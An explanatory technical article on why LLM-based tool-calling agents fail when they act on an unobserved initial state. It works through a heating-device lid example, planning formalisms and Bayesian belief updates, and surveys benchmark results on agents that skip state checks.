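# Why LLM agents fail when they assume the wrong initial state

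## What does it mean to assume an initial state?

A researcher tells an AI system to load a vial into a heating device whose lid is closed. The text the system receives doesn't mention the lid, and the system issues the loading command as if the lid were open. Mistakes like this can happen wherever software built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, operates laboratory equipment, a household robot or other software. The action would have been right from a different initial state, but the system had no evidence that it was starting from that state.

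The terms for describing the mistake come partly from AI planning, a field older than language models, and partly from the engineering of current systems. An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions in a loop and reading their results. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines an agent more formally as a function from its history of calls and observations to its next call. The model only writes text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as `load_vial()`. The *harness*, the software around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The harness also builds that input, so it largely determines whether the agent has any information about the lid. In the joint statement *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and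 Agent Memory Management* (2026), Khan argued that the harness, meaning retrieval, tools, memory and orchestration, largely determines how reliable an agent is.

The *state* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, such as "the lid is closed", and the *initial state* is the state when the agent begins its task. A *precondition* is a fact that must hold for an action to work (the lid must be open to load a vial), and an *effect* is what the action changes (the vial is now inside). An *observation* is information the agent receives about the state through a sensor, an image or a tool result. In planning, *partial observability* means that observations leave part of the state hidden. The agent's *belief* is what it takes the state to be, in the sense that its calls would make sense in that state. Using the term doesn't imply that the agent has an inner life.

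*Memory* is information that the harness keeps and places in the model's input, or that the agent can retrieve. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates a long-term store, which persists across sessions, from a short-term workspace for the current session. An explicit record such as "lid: closed" is a *state description* and could be kept in either. In *State and Memory is All You Need*, Muhoberac, Parikh and colleagues (2025) gave agents a memory of this general kind for work with devices such as microwave synthesizers.

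### A constructed example: four tools and a lid

The heating device in this example is invented, though its routine is realistic: a workflow on Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed* also opens a device's door, moves a vial in and closes the door again. Two facts describe the device. The lid is open or closed, and the vial is in or out. The agent has four tools:

- `open_lid()` has no precondition and leaves the lid open.
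- `load_vial()` needs an open lid and the vial out, and leaves the vial in.
- `close_lid()` has no precondition and leaves the lid closed.
- `heat()` needs a closed lid and the vial in. It heats the vial and moves nothing.

The vial starts outside, and the task is to heat it. If the lid starts open, three calls suffice: `load_vial()`, `close_lid()`, `heat()`. None of them can go, because heating needs the vial inside under a closed lid and only the first two calls bring that about. If the lid starts closed, loading is impossible until `open_lid()` has run, and the shortest plan has four calls. The two plans differ by that one call at the front. Whether the agent needs it depends on a fact that the request "heat the vial" does not contain. (The four-call plan happens to work from either starting position, which not every device allows.)

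Suppose the agent believes the lid is open when it is closed, and runs the three-call plan. Suppose also that the device ignores impossible calls and the agent receives no error message.

| Call | Agent's belief afterwards | Actual state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | lid open, vial out | lid closed, vial out |
| `load_vial()` | lid open, vial in | lid closed, vial out |
| `close_lid()` | lid closed, vial in | lid closed, vial out |
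| `heat()` | lid closed, vial in and heated | lid closed, vial out and cold |

The actual state never changes. Loading fails because the lid is closed, `close_lid()` has no effect because the lid is already shut, and heating fails because the chamber is empty. The agent starts with the wrong belief that the lid is open, and after the failed loading it also wrongly believes that the vial is inside. After `close_lid()`, its belief about the lid is correct by accident. Inspecting the lid at the end would therefore not reveal the original mistake, and if `heat()` did return an error, the message would be about the missing vial. Finding the cause requires the full list of calls and a record of whether the lid was open before the first one.

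### The same problem in planning notation

Classical planning is the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions from an explicit model of what each action does. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write a planning task as Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and G the set of goal states. The transition function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a state. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* only if γ(*s*, *a*) is defined. A plan is valid if, starting from s₀, every action is applicable in the state in which it is taken and the last state is a goal state.

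A compact way of filling in γ appears in Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*. A state is the set of facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, a set of facts it adds and a set it deletes:

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*) if the preconditions of *a* hold in *s*, and undefined otherwise.

Three names are enough to describe the heating device: `lid_open`, `vial_in` and `heated`, which expresses the goal. The lid is closed in any state without `lid_open`. If the lid starts open, s₀ = {`lid_open`}, and the three-call plan runs through {`lid_open`, `vial_in`} and {`vial_in`} to {`vial_in`, `heated`}, which satisfies the goal. If the lid starts closed, s₀ is the empty set. The plan is then invalid at its first step, because the precondition `lid_open` is missing and γ(∅, `load_vial`) is undefined.

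Whether a plan is valid therefore depends on the initial state as well as the plan. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the manual for the Planning Domain Definition Language, a common format for stating planning problems, requires that a solution's actions be feasible from the given initial situation and that the goal hold at the end. The same dependence applies to ordinary software tools. In a vehicle-control example in *Turnslide* (2026), a method for generating tool-calling dialogues, the engine cannot start until the doors are locked and the brake is pressed, so starting it takes one fewer call if the doors are already locked.

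Classical planners receive the initial state, s₀, as part of the problem, and it is correct by definition. Weld (1999), in *Recent Advances in AI Planning*, listed "omniscience on the part of the agent" among the field's simplifying assumptions. Other formalisms allow for agents that know less. In *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, Lobo, Mendez and Taylor represent an agent's knowledge as the set of states it might be in. If an agent knows that the vial is out and cold but knows nothing about the lid, it has two candidate states, ∅ (lid closed) and {`lid_open`}. It can rule one out by looking at the lid. An agent *assumes* an initial state when it acts as though only one candidate remained, even though its observations and instructions leave several.

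The older formalisms do not allow an agent to treat an unknown fact as known. Lobo and colleagues allow an agent's knowledge to be incomplete but require it to be correct. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* makes the same requirement and classifies each fact as known true, known false or unknown. Nothing enforces this requirement on a language model, so it can act on a definite value for a fact without any observation to support that value.

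*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that assume missing facts with agents that don't. The "aggressive" agents give every missing fact a value, taken from background knowledge or supplied statistics, and plan all the way to the goal. The "conservative" agents may rely only on stated or observed facts, so they plan to an intermediate point and extend the plan after seeing more. In one test environment, the model learns which room it is in and which room holds a coin, but not how any of the rooms connect. An aggressive agent has to assume a floor plan and follow it until a move fails. Assuming can therefore be a deliberate policy with some merit. It is also different from being wrong, since an agent that assumes a lid is open has still made an assumption if the lid turns out to be open.

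### What a prompt leaves unsaid

A planning file leaves facts out too, but its readers know to assume that whatever it does not list as true is false. This is the *closed-world assumption*, which Ghallab and colleagues made the default in PDDL except for domains declared open-world.

Under the rule, any fact that isn't listed counts as false, even if it is actually true. If the heating device's list of initial facts is empty, `lid_open` is not listed, so the lid counts as closed and a planner returns the four-call plan. If the file's author had named the fact `lid_closed` instead, the same empty list would mean an open lid, and the planner would return the three-call plan. The author therefore has to know the rule and list every fact that is true.

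*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) compares three conventions for treating a fact that is neither stated nor derivable. Under the open-world assumption, the fact is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, it is false. Under the *local* closed-world assumption, it is false only if it belongs to a kind of fact that someone has declared complete. In the paper's example, a record shows that a piece of software passed its tests but doesn't mention approval for release. If the record lists all approvals, the software has not been approved, but if the record is partial, its approval status is unknown. Similarly, if a device log captures every movement of the lid and shows none, an agent can conclude that the lid has not moved. It can't conclude this from a scientist's chat message that doesn't mention the lid.

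A prompt in ordinary language has no such rule. A speaker who says "Load the vial" may not mention the lid because they can see that it is open, because they haven't looked, or because they expect the agent to open it without being told. Speakers also rely on a looser default, that things are as one would expect unless somebody says otherwise. This default works well except in unusual cases, and the computer scientist John McCarthy tried to capture it in a logic called circumscription. *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022) uses the word "situation" for an unforeseen state of the world that may defeat a solution that normally works. A closed lid is a situation in this sense for an agent whose usual plan begins with loading. The speaker can also be mistaken about the initial state. Sikes and Sreedharan's formal model gives the person a separate initial state, the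 one the person believes the machine is starting from, because it may differ from the true one.

When the prompt states the convention, some models almost always apply it correctly, but others often don't. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models 320 small scenarios, each under all three conventions, and stated the convention every time. In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer depends on the convention. Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right in 99% of those 192. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 77%, although its accuracy over all questions was 94%. Mistral Medium 3.5 was right in only 57% of the cases where a local declaration of completeness made unstated facts false, and it often answered "unknown" instead.

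That last error is over-cautious, the opposite of the error at the closed lid, and the difference between the tasks probably matters. In the benchmark, the models were asked directly about the missing fact and could answer "unknown". Even in the version with actions, one of the three choices was to request more information, and several models chose it too often. The researcher at the heating device asks the agent to load a vial, without asking whether the lid is open.

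A system can also assume that a fact is initially true because an action requires it. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a paper on turning prose descriptions into PDDL, includes a component that repairs incomplete initial states. The component is prompted to work out which initial facts would satisfy each action's preconditions and add any that are missing, such as that a robot's arm is empty. The prompt also restricts it to facts that must be true given the specification. Without that restriction, the same reasoning would add `lid_open` to the heating device's initial state because loading requires it.

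### Four gaps behind one wrong call

Suppose a log shows `load_vial()` issued against a closed lid. Four different gaps could have produced that entry.

An agent may try to load a device while its lid is closed for several reasons. It may lack the *fact*, if it knows that loading needs an open lid but hasn't been told that this lid is closed. It may lack the *rule*, if its input includes "lid: closed" but the tool's description never mentions the lid. It may have both and fail to *combine* them. Or it may lose *track* of its own actions, closing the lid and then, two calls later, loading as if the lid were still open.

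Changing the input and rerunning the task distinguishes most of these cases. If adding the sentence "the lid is closed" fixes the mistake, the agent lacked the fact. If the input already included the fact and a fuller tool description fixes the mistake, the agent lacked the rule. If the agent still makes the wrong call when given both, it is failing to combine them. The log shows when the agent lost track of the state, because its initial belief was correct until one of its own later calls made it false.

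Published evaluations classify these failures differently. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) tests agents on text-adventure games and distinguishes Rule Learning (working out the environment's constraints from feedback), Situated Awareness (keeping an accurate picture of the current state) and Strategic Action (choosing actions that advance the goal). Failures of Rule Learning correspond roughly to the missing rule. Lost track falls under Situated Awareness, and the paper's example is an agent that reads a file it has just deleted. Automatic detectors for Rule Learning and Situated Awareness found between 4.4 and 9.5 failures per game for the ten best-scoring models, compared with a median of 32 across all 76 configurations.

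However, those detectors would miss the closed-lid failure. They count a Rule Learning failure only when an agent repeats an action that has already caused an error, and a Situated Awareness failure only when it refers to an object that does not exist or is out of reach. An agent that tries for the first time to load a device that is present but closed does neither, so the low counts for strong models are weak evidence of how often they assume an initial state.

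Failure to combine information is easiest to see when the text leaves nothing out. In one condition of the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the model received a description of the initial situation and every action's requirements and effects, then had to write a complete plan without acting. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Missing facts or rules are unlikely to explain the other 22%, so the models must mostly have failed to combine the information or to track changes from one step of the plan to the next. Huang and colleagues found a clear case of failing to track changes. One of their methods did worse than the others even with full information because it did not update the agent's location in the PDDL it wrote. They classed this as a state-tracking error, separate from any effect of assuming.

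The failure in the title comes from a missing fact. The agent has the rule, or could apply it, but starts from a state that it was not given and did not observe. Related gaps still matter because they make the evidence harder to interpret. If success rates rise when a harness begins to supply a running description of the state, the description may have filled in an unknown initial fact, or it may have reminded the agent of changes it made itself. An experiment that does not vary the two separately cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

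### An error, some damage, or nothing at all

The same call, made from the same belief, can end in very different ways depending on how the device and its software respond.

In the mildest case, a call based on a wrong assumption returns an error. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), a test of tool use on a simulated phone, the tool for sending messages raises a connection error when cellular service is off. The agent should then switch the service on and try again, so the wrong assumption adds a failed call and a repair step. How much the error helps depends on its wording. "Loading failed: lid closed" includes the fact the agent was missing, but if the message is just "failed", the agent has to guess the cause. Of the five game collections in the suite by Cui and colleagues, only the household tasks of ALFWorld do not return specific details when an action fails.

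Other wrong calls do damage. In laboratory automation, Science Jubilee's *Tool Crash Detection* warns that labware forgotten on the machine's deck can lead to a collision with the moving tool. The outcome may be a restart, thousands of dollars of damage, or spilled chemicals and crush injuries. Lobo and colleagues give a case with the same structure in two lines of their notation, for a robot that must replace the bulb of a halogen lamp:

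- *changeBulb* **causes** *bulbFixed* **if** ¬*switchOn*
- *changeBulb* **causes** *burnOut* **if** *switchOn*

The robot can carry out the action in both states, but in one it completes the task and in the other the heat of the bulb destroys its circuits. It can only toggle the lamp, so if it doesn't know the switch's position beforehand, it won't know it afterwards. No fixed sequence of actions is therefore safe, and the robot has to look at the switch first. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built this severity into their simulator, which ends the episode when an action's preconditions fail, because they reason that such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in a deployed system. A malformed call, such as one naming a tool that does not exist, returns an error and changes nothing.

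Finally, a wrong assumption about the initial state may produce no visible error. The PDDL manual by Ghallab and colleagues gives a small example, an action that puts an object into a briefcase. If the object and the briefcase are in different places, the action still runs but has no effect. A heating device could behave the same way. Its `load_vial()` might report "done" once the arm has finished moving, and its `heat()` might warm whatever is in the chamber, even if that is only air. The log would then show three successful calls, but the researcher would pick up a vial that had never been heated, and any measurement made on it would be recorded as a result for a heated sample. An evaluation that counted error messages would score the run as clean. Finding the mistake would require checking the final state or the vial.

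## Why does a tool-calling agent act on a state it has not been told?

*LLM-State* (Chen, Xiao and Hsu, 2023) lists unmet preconditions as a common type of failure in household robots that follow written instructions, such as when a robot places items in a cabinet without opening it first. The planner received the names of visible objects, the robot's location and a list of actions such as `placein` and `open`. It did not receive the actions' preconditions or whether the cabinet was open, and the only feedback it received after each action was whether the action had worked.

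To address this, they had the language model keep a record of each relevant object's attributes, plus a prose summary of past actions and the likely reasons for failures. In one example, a robot can't put a second slice of bread into a toaster, and the model suggests that the first slice is in the way. The record helps once something has gone wrong. But the model builds it from object names, past actions and their outcomes, so it can only guess a cabinet door's initial position or infer it from a failed attempt.

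A missing fact only partly explains the wrong call, because the agent could have checked before acting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. Different causes arise at different points in that loop, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Step in the loop | Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
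| The harness builds the input | Tool definitions omit preconditions and current facts | The omission is documented, but its effect on the model has not been isolated |
| The model writes a plan | It fills gaps with what is usual in text | Hypothesis |
| The model picks the next call | It repeats a frequent sequence | Shown for software that replays sequences, inferred for models |
| An observation lacks something the task needs | The agent doesn't search for it | Training experiments, mostly with small models |
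| The harness adds the result to the log | The log contains no estimate of the state | Mathematical argument and one small experiment |

### Tool definitions leave out the state

In the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the listed parts of a tool definition include a name, a description, a schema for the arguments, an optional schema for the output, and optional annotations about the tool's behavior. None of the listed fields is for preconditions or the current value of a fact. A developer can put preconditions in the free-text description, but doesn't have to.

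Here are two possible definitions of `load_vial`. Both are invented, and both use the schema that the protocol recommends for a tool without arguments.

```json
{
  "name": "load_vial",
  "description": "Loads the vial into the heating device.",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object", "additionalProperties": false }
}
```

```json
{
  "name": "load_vial",
  "description": "Loads the vial into the heating device. The lid must be open and the vial outside. This tool does not open the lid.",
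  "inputSchema": { "type": "object", "additionalProperties": false }
}
```

With the first definition, the agent has to work out from general knowledge that a closed lid blocks loading. The second includes this rule. Neither gives the lid's current position, so even an agent that reads the second definition carefully still does not know whether the lid is open or closed.

A harness could in principle rewrite the tool description every time the lid moved, but this would undo much of the benefit of storing the tool list. A later revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that listing tools in a fixed order lets clients store the list and reuse it. Current facts therefore usually have to reach the model another way, such as through a tool result or the agent's memory.

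Developers often neglect even the fixed part of a tool definition. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the protocol and found 7,894 cases of repeated tool names, 3,572 confusing descriptions of what a tool does, and 3,093 missing descriptions of return values. These counts make it unlikely that developers document preconditions consistently, although they don't measure missing preconditions.

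Babu and Iyer argue in *Contract2Tool* (2026) that standard schemas describe how to call a tool but not when a call is appropriate or what state it requires. They tested four models on 102 office tasks with a library of 100 synthetic tools. The agents completed 77.5% of the tasks when all the tools were visible, and 99.0% when a filter used hand-written preconditions and effects to show only the next useful tool.

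The filter, not the model, used the preconditions to reduce the choice from 100 tools to one, so the gain shouldn't be credited to models knowing the preconditions. With all 100 tools visible, the agents averaged 1.46 wrong-tool calls per task but only 0.03 premature ones, so most of the trouble was in choosing among tools.

In the same paper, Babu and Iyer also asked models to infer each tool's preconditions from different amounts of documentation, and scored the answers on a scale where 1 means complete and correct. The average score was 0.77 when models saw only the tools' names, and 0.99 when they also saw descriptions and schemas. The scores probably improved because the preconditions in their examples are things like an event identifier, which a calendar tool needs to update an event and would normally take as an argument. But `load_vial()` has no arguments, so its schema doesn't indicate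 that a lid is involved.

### Filling the gap with what is usual in text

Recipes rarely include opening the oven door before putting the tray in, because any cook will do that without being told. Laboratory protocols leave out similar steps, such as opening a machine's lid before loading it. A model trained on such text could therefore write a fluent plan that goes straight to loading. On this account, the agent acts without any reasoning about whether the lid is open.

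This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) write that a model's prior knowledge often doesn't match an environment's rules and that relying on it blindly leads to errors. They offer this as a premise and don't test it. Babu and Iyer report a small, similar case. Several models inferred that a calendar search tool produces a list of events, as a person would expect, but the next tool in the workflow needed the identifier of one particular event. The models were mistaken about the tool's effect rather than a precondition, and Babu and Iyer accept that "a list" is a reasonable description.

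Assuming that the usual thing has happened can also be useful. The *LLM-State* planner depends on such assumptions. After a robot heats milk in a microwave, the model records the milk as hot, although no sensor has measured it. Training a model never to fill in unobserved facts would also prevent useful inferences like this one.

The hypothesis that textual habits cause the omission can be tested by giving agents two devices with identical tools and rules, where written instructions for only the first kind of device usually mention opening the door. If the hypothesis is right, agents should skip the opening step more often with the second device.

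### Repeating a familiar sequence

Agents' tool calls follow regular patterns. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2026) recorded 6,014 calls by an agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The agent followed `go_to` with `look_around` 88.7% of the time. Without any context, the uncertainty about the next tool was 3.50 bits, equivalent to choosing among about eleven equally likely tools. Knowing the previous two tools reduced it to 1.93 bits, equivalent to about four tools.

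AutoTool uses these patterns to save money. It keeps a graph of which tools have followed which, and scores each candidate for the next call by its past frequency and by how well its description fits the agent's current reasoning. If the best score passes a threshold and the software can fill in the arguments, it makes the call without consulting the language model. Jia and Li describe three ways in which this goes wrong, all from household tasks:

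- An agent holding a CD at a desk was supposed to put it in a safe. AutoTool issued `put cd 1 in/on drawer 1`, which was the wrong destination and also out of reach.
- An agent had just picked up a bar of soap from a countertop. AutoTool sent it to the same countertop, and nothing happened.
- An agent arrived at a sink. Going somewhere and then opening something is a common pair of actions, so AutoTool issued `open sinkbasin 1`, although a sink basin has nothing to open.

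The CD case most resembles the closed lid, because the action was possible in general but one of its preconditions didn't hold at that moment. In the sink case, the agent did the opposite and added an opening step where none was needed.

In the household simulation ALFWorld, only 22% to 30% of AutoTool's attempts to fill in arguments produced a working call, depending on the setup, compared with 67% to 77% for queries to an academic database. Jia and Li suggest that the database's structured inputs explain the gap. It may also be that a database query doesn't depend on where the agent is standing or what it is holding.

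In all three cases, however, the graph chose the call, not the language model. The cases show what happens when an agent chooses calls by frequency instead of checking the current state, but they don't show that language models themselves choose this way. The regular patterns don't show this either, because a perfectly careful agent would also open a lid before loading nearly every time. Some habits even protect against wrong assumptions. An agent that always looks around after entering a room will notice many things it would otherwise have to assume.

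### Failing to look for what is missing

Agents sometimes carry on even when an observation makes it fairly clear that something is missing. Liu and colleagues describe a ScienceWorld task to turn on a red light bulb. The instructions are to focus on the bulb first and then build a circuit, but the description of the room contains no red bulb. The agent should search the other rooms, but it tries to focus on the bulb anyway, and the command fails. It keeps doing this as training continues, and its score stops improving.

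The agent had better information here than at the closed lid, because it could have compared the instruction with the description of the room. Liu and colleagues blame the training method, GRPO, which runs several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above average. Each attempt produces only a score, with no record of why it failed. Their alternative has the model write itself tips after each attempt and gives it extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This method improved on GRPO by 128.6% in ScienceWorld. The result supports their view that too little exploration limited the agent, but the method changes several things at once and the light bulb is only one example.

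Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, looked for an earlier cause in how well the model understands its current state. They used reinforcement learning to train small models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. The model had improved at one way of playing and lost others, which the researchers call exploration collapse.

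They then changed what the model knew about the board:

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Single-attempt success in Sokoban |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the raw board | 25.6% |
| The same, with coordinates of the player, boxes and targets added | 52.7% |
| Coordinates, after practice at describing the current state and predicting the next | 59.8% |
| The same practice, using the model's own state descriptions instead of the true ones | 39.2% |

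Writing down a state helped only when the state was correct. A separate test replaced the coordinates with random ones in the same format, and success stayed low throughout training. This is the best experimental evidence that a poor grasp of the state makes agents explore badly.

The Sokoban result doesn't apply directly to the lid. A Sokoban board is fully visible, so these models had trouble reading a state that was in their input, whereas the agent at the heating device isn't given the state at all. The results come from single training runs, and adding coordinates lowered one 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 31.4% to 26.2%. The collapse also didn't occur in ALFWorld, whose cabinets and drawers resemble a lid much more than a grid of boxes does.

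### A log of events is not an estimate of the state

The model chooses its next action by reading a growing log of calls and results in its input. *NeSyFS* (2026) criticizes this practice for treating the interaction history as a substitute for the hidden state. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) turn this criticism into a mathematical argument that an agent needs a probability for each state it might be in, and that a log doesn't contain these probabilities.

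The standard way to calculate such probabilities is a Bayesian update in two steps. Let b(*s*) be the probability that the agent is in state *s*. The first step accounts for what the latest action *a* may have changed:

b̄(*s′*) = Σₛ T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · b(*s*)

T is the probability that the action turns state *s* into state *s′*. The second step accounts for the new observation *o*:

b′(*s′*) = Z(*o* | *s′*, *a*) · b̄(*s′*) / N

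Z is the probability of getting that observation if the state is now *s′*. N is the sum of the numerators over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the heating device has a lid sensor that is right nine times out of ten and a hinge that sometimes sticks, so `open_lid()` fails to open a closed lid one time in twenty. The agent starts with no idea whether the lid is open.

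| Event | Probability that the lid is closed | Probability that it is open |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The sensor reads "closed" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| `open_lid()` runs | 0.045 | 0.955 |
| The sensor reads "open" | 0.005 | 0.995 |

The third row comes from the first formula. The lid was already open with probability 0.1, and it stays open. It was closed with probability 0.9, and a closed lid opens 95% of the time, which adds 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 for a total of 0.955. Without this step, the two sensor readings would cancel out and the agent would be back at 50–50. An earlier version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's algorithm left the step out by mistake.

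The arithmetic also shows which log entries give information about the state. If `load_vial()` returns "done" whether or not the vial went in, Z is the same for an open and a closed lid, so the probabilities don't change, even though "done" looks like confirmation in a text log. Different logs can also justify the same belief. With this sensor, the readings "closed, open, closed" leave the probability of a closed lid at 0.9, the same as a single "closed" would. A model may still act differently on the two logs because their texts differ.

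Chattopadhayay and Halder therefore calculate the probabilities outside the model, in software they call the Belief-State Engine, and show the model only the result. They claim that "no amount of reasoning over raw text recovers what Bayesian conditioning gives automatically."

That claim is too strong in principle. The calculation uses only the starting probabilities, the values of T and Z, and the sequence of actions and observations, so a model with all of these in its input has everything it needs. It could write out the sums above or run a few lines of code. The paper concedes that the full history contains the information. The remaining claim, that models don't do the calculation reliably when they simply read a log, is empirical. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) starts from the same assumption, giving the language model its own imperfect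 update rule and comparing it with an exact one. *PABU* (2026) is more hopeful and trains a single model both to maintain a short written belief and to act on it.

The experiments don't settle the claim either. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a classic problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. With the engine, the model listened 1.45 times on average and chose correctly in 38 of 40 games. When it saw only the latest observation, it never listened and chose correctly in 32 of 40. The results were the same when it kept its own belief in prose.

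The difference is in the expected direction, but it is fragile. When the researchers ran the engine again with the same settings, it succeeded in 21 of 25 games, or 84%, close to the other two agents' 80%. The prose belief may not have been a fair comparison, because its recorded probabilities were on average exactly as uncertain as a 50–50 guess, which is also what the scoring software entered whenever it couldn't read a summary. On a larger task with 64 possible states, the engine did not clearly improve the score. Most importantly, the researchers' claim is about agents that reason step by step or work from a running log, and they planned to test one of each but ran neither because of cost.

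Even a perfect calculation would not remove the problem of the initial state, because the update needs starting probabilities. If the agent starts by giving the closed lid a probability of 0, multiplying by Z leaves it at 0, whatever the sensor reads. An agent that starts at 50–50 will reach the right answer after a look or two. The researchers planned a test with wrong starting probabilities, which would have been the most direct test of a mistaken initial state, but did not run it.

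## How often do agents act without knowing the state?

To isolate the closed-lid failure, a benchmark would hide one fact about the initial state that blocks the task, let the agent discover it easily, and keep the rules, images and plan simple. None of the four benchmarks below does all of this. Each measures a similar problem alongside other causes of failure, so its overall failure rate is not the rate of closed-lid failures.

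### Acting without looking

The most direct measurement comes from the formal-semantics study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, published in October 2026. The study has a condition in which models write a complete plan from a full description, and an online condition in which an agent works through tools, starting with only the instruction to solve the current episode. Seven of the agent's nine tools, including `get_task_overview`, `list_actions` and `get_state`, return information and change nothing. The other two are `act`, which carries out one action, and `submit`, which ends the run. An action whose preconditions don't hold also ends the run. The prompt includes a warning about this and advice to call `get_state` when unsure.

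The 50 tasks cover five settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, distributing traffic across servers and assigning hospital beds. Ten of the tasks have no solution. A PDDL model hidden from the agent determines whether each action is possible. The agent can retrieve the state with one call, so the test measures whether agents check it.

In one task, two servers each handle one block of traffic, and a third block is waiting. The agent must put all three blocks on the first server and switch the second one off. A server can be switched off only when its load is zero, and the second server starts with a load of one, so an agent that begins with `power-off` ends the run immediately. GPT-4o solved the task by reading the overview, the list of actions and the current state, moving the traffic, and then switching the second server off.

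That run was unusual. The study tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) in 600 online runs. Runs averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 calls to `get_state`. Agents checked the state immediately before only 7.3% of their actions, and they never checked it in 58% of the runs that included any action. Impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks and accounted for 84% of the failures.

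The 7.3% may overstate how careless the agents were. Only the agent's actions change the state in these settings, so an agent that reads the initial state once can work out every later state. In its successful server run, GPT-4o checked the state once and then took four actions, a rate of 25%. An agent that never calls `get_state` may also have read the task overview, which for the server task lists the servers that are on and the traffic on each. The 58% may therefore include agents that knew something about the initial state.

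Models also plan many impossible actions when no facts are missing. When the same models had the full description of a solvable task, 46% to 64% of their written plans contained an impossible action, depending on the prompting method.

GPT-4o had the best success rate on solvable tasks both when models wrote a plan in advance (77.5%) and when they worked online (40.0%). The environment did not force this drop, because an online agent can get everything in the full description from four information calls, then write the same plan and carry it out within its budget. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues argue that rare checking can't explain the drop, because models that plan in advance never check anything. They suspect that online agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan. However, the models that planned in advance had the initial state in their prompt, while the online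 agents had it only if they fetched it. The study's rates count calls for the current state but not calls for the overview, so they can't show whether online agents did worse because they lacked the initial state or because they acted without a complete plan.

In one of the study's unsolvable tasks, a robot has to move balls between rooms, but neither of its grippers is free at the start and neither holds a ball, so it can never pick one up. Models that had the starting state in their prompt correctly answered that the task was impossible in 13 of 24 runs, while agents that had to fetch the state did so in none of 12. The samples are small, the two groups worked under different prompts, and an agent that tried to pick up a ball had no second chance. Still, this is the study's clearest sign that agents are more likely to miss an initial fact that makes a task impossible when they have to fetch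 it.

In one version of the agent, another call to the same model reviewed every proposed action, but this didn't help. The reviewer saw the same log as the agent and had no tools. Impossible actions ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer also rejected so many proposals that 15.0% of these runs used up their budget, compared with 0.6% without it. If the agent hasn't checked the server's load, the reviewer has no better basis than the agent for judging `power-off`.

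### Settings that nobody checked

In the server task, a wrong assumption stops the run, but on a phone it often has no effect that the agent can see. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this kind of failure with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, using a file that lists the state of each app or setting, the available actions and some hidden rules. The agent receives the user's request and the list of actions. It can read the current settings by calling actions such as `get_audio_settings`, but it can't ask the user anything. A scenario typically has three to five pass criteria, and the agent fails if it misses any of them.

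In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The phone's mono setting is off, so each earbud would play only one stereo channel. The audio balance is at 0.85 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), so one listener would hear the podcast much more quietly. To pass, the agent must connect the AirPods, turn mono on, bring the balance close to 0.5 and leave the podcast playing.

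GPT-5 passed because it read the audio settings first. Across 11 models, 89% turned mono on but only 11% also centered the balance. Turning mono on mostly takes general knowledge about sharing earbuds, but whether the balance needs centering depends on the initial state. If the slider had started at 0.5, an agent that never touched it would have met the balance criterion. Skipping `open_lid()` is likewise harmless if the lid is already open.

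Several other scenarios fail for the same reason:

- A user wants captions during a lecture, and the agent turns them on in the phone's settings. The audio is actually going to an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Agents made this mistake in 73% of the scenarios of this type, across eight models.
- A user at a theater rehearsal wants calls to show as a flashing light. The phone is already in silent mode, where the flash needs a second setting, and agents missed that setting in 67% of such scenarios.
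- A user wants old documents archived. Some are waiting for legal review, which the files' metadata would reveal, and 68% of the agents didn't read it.

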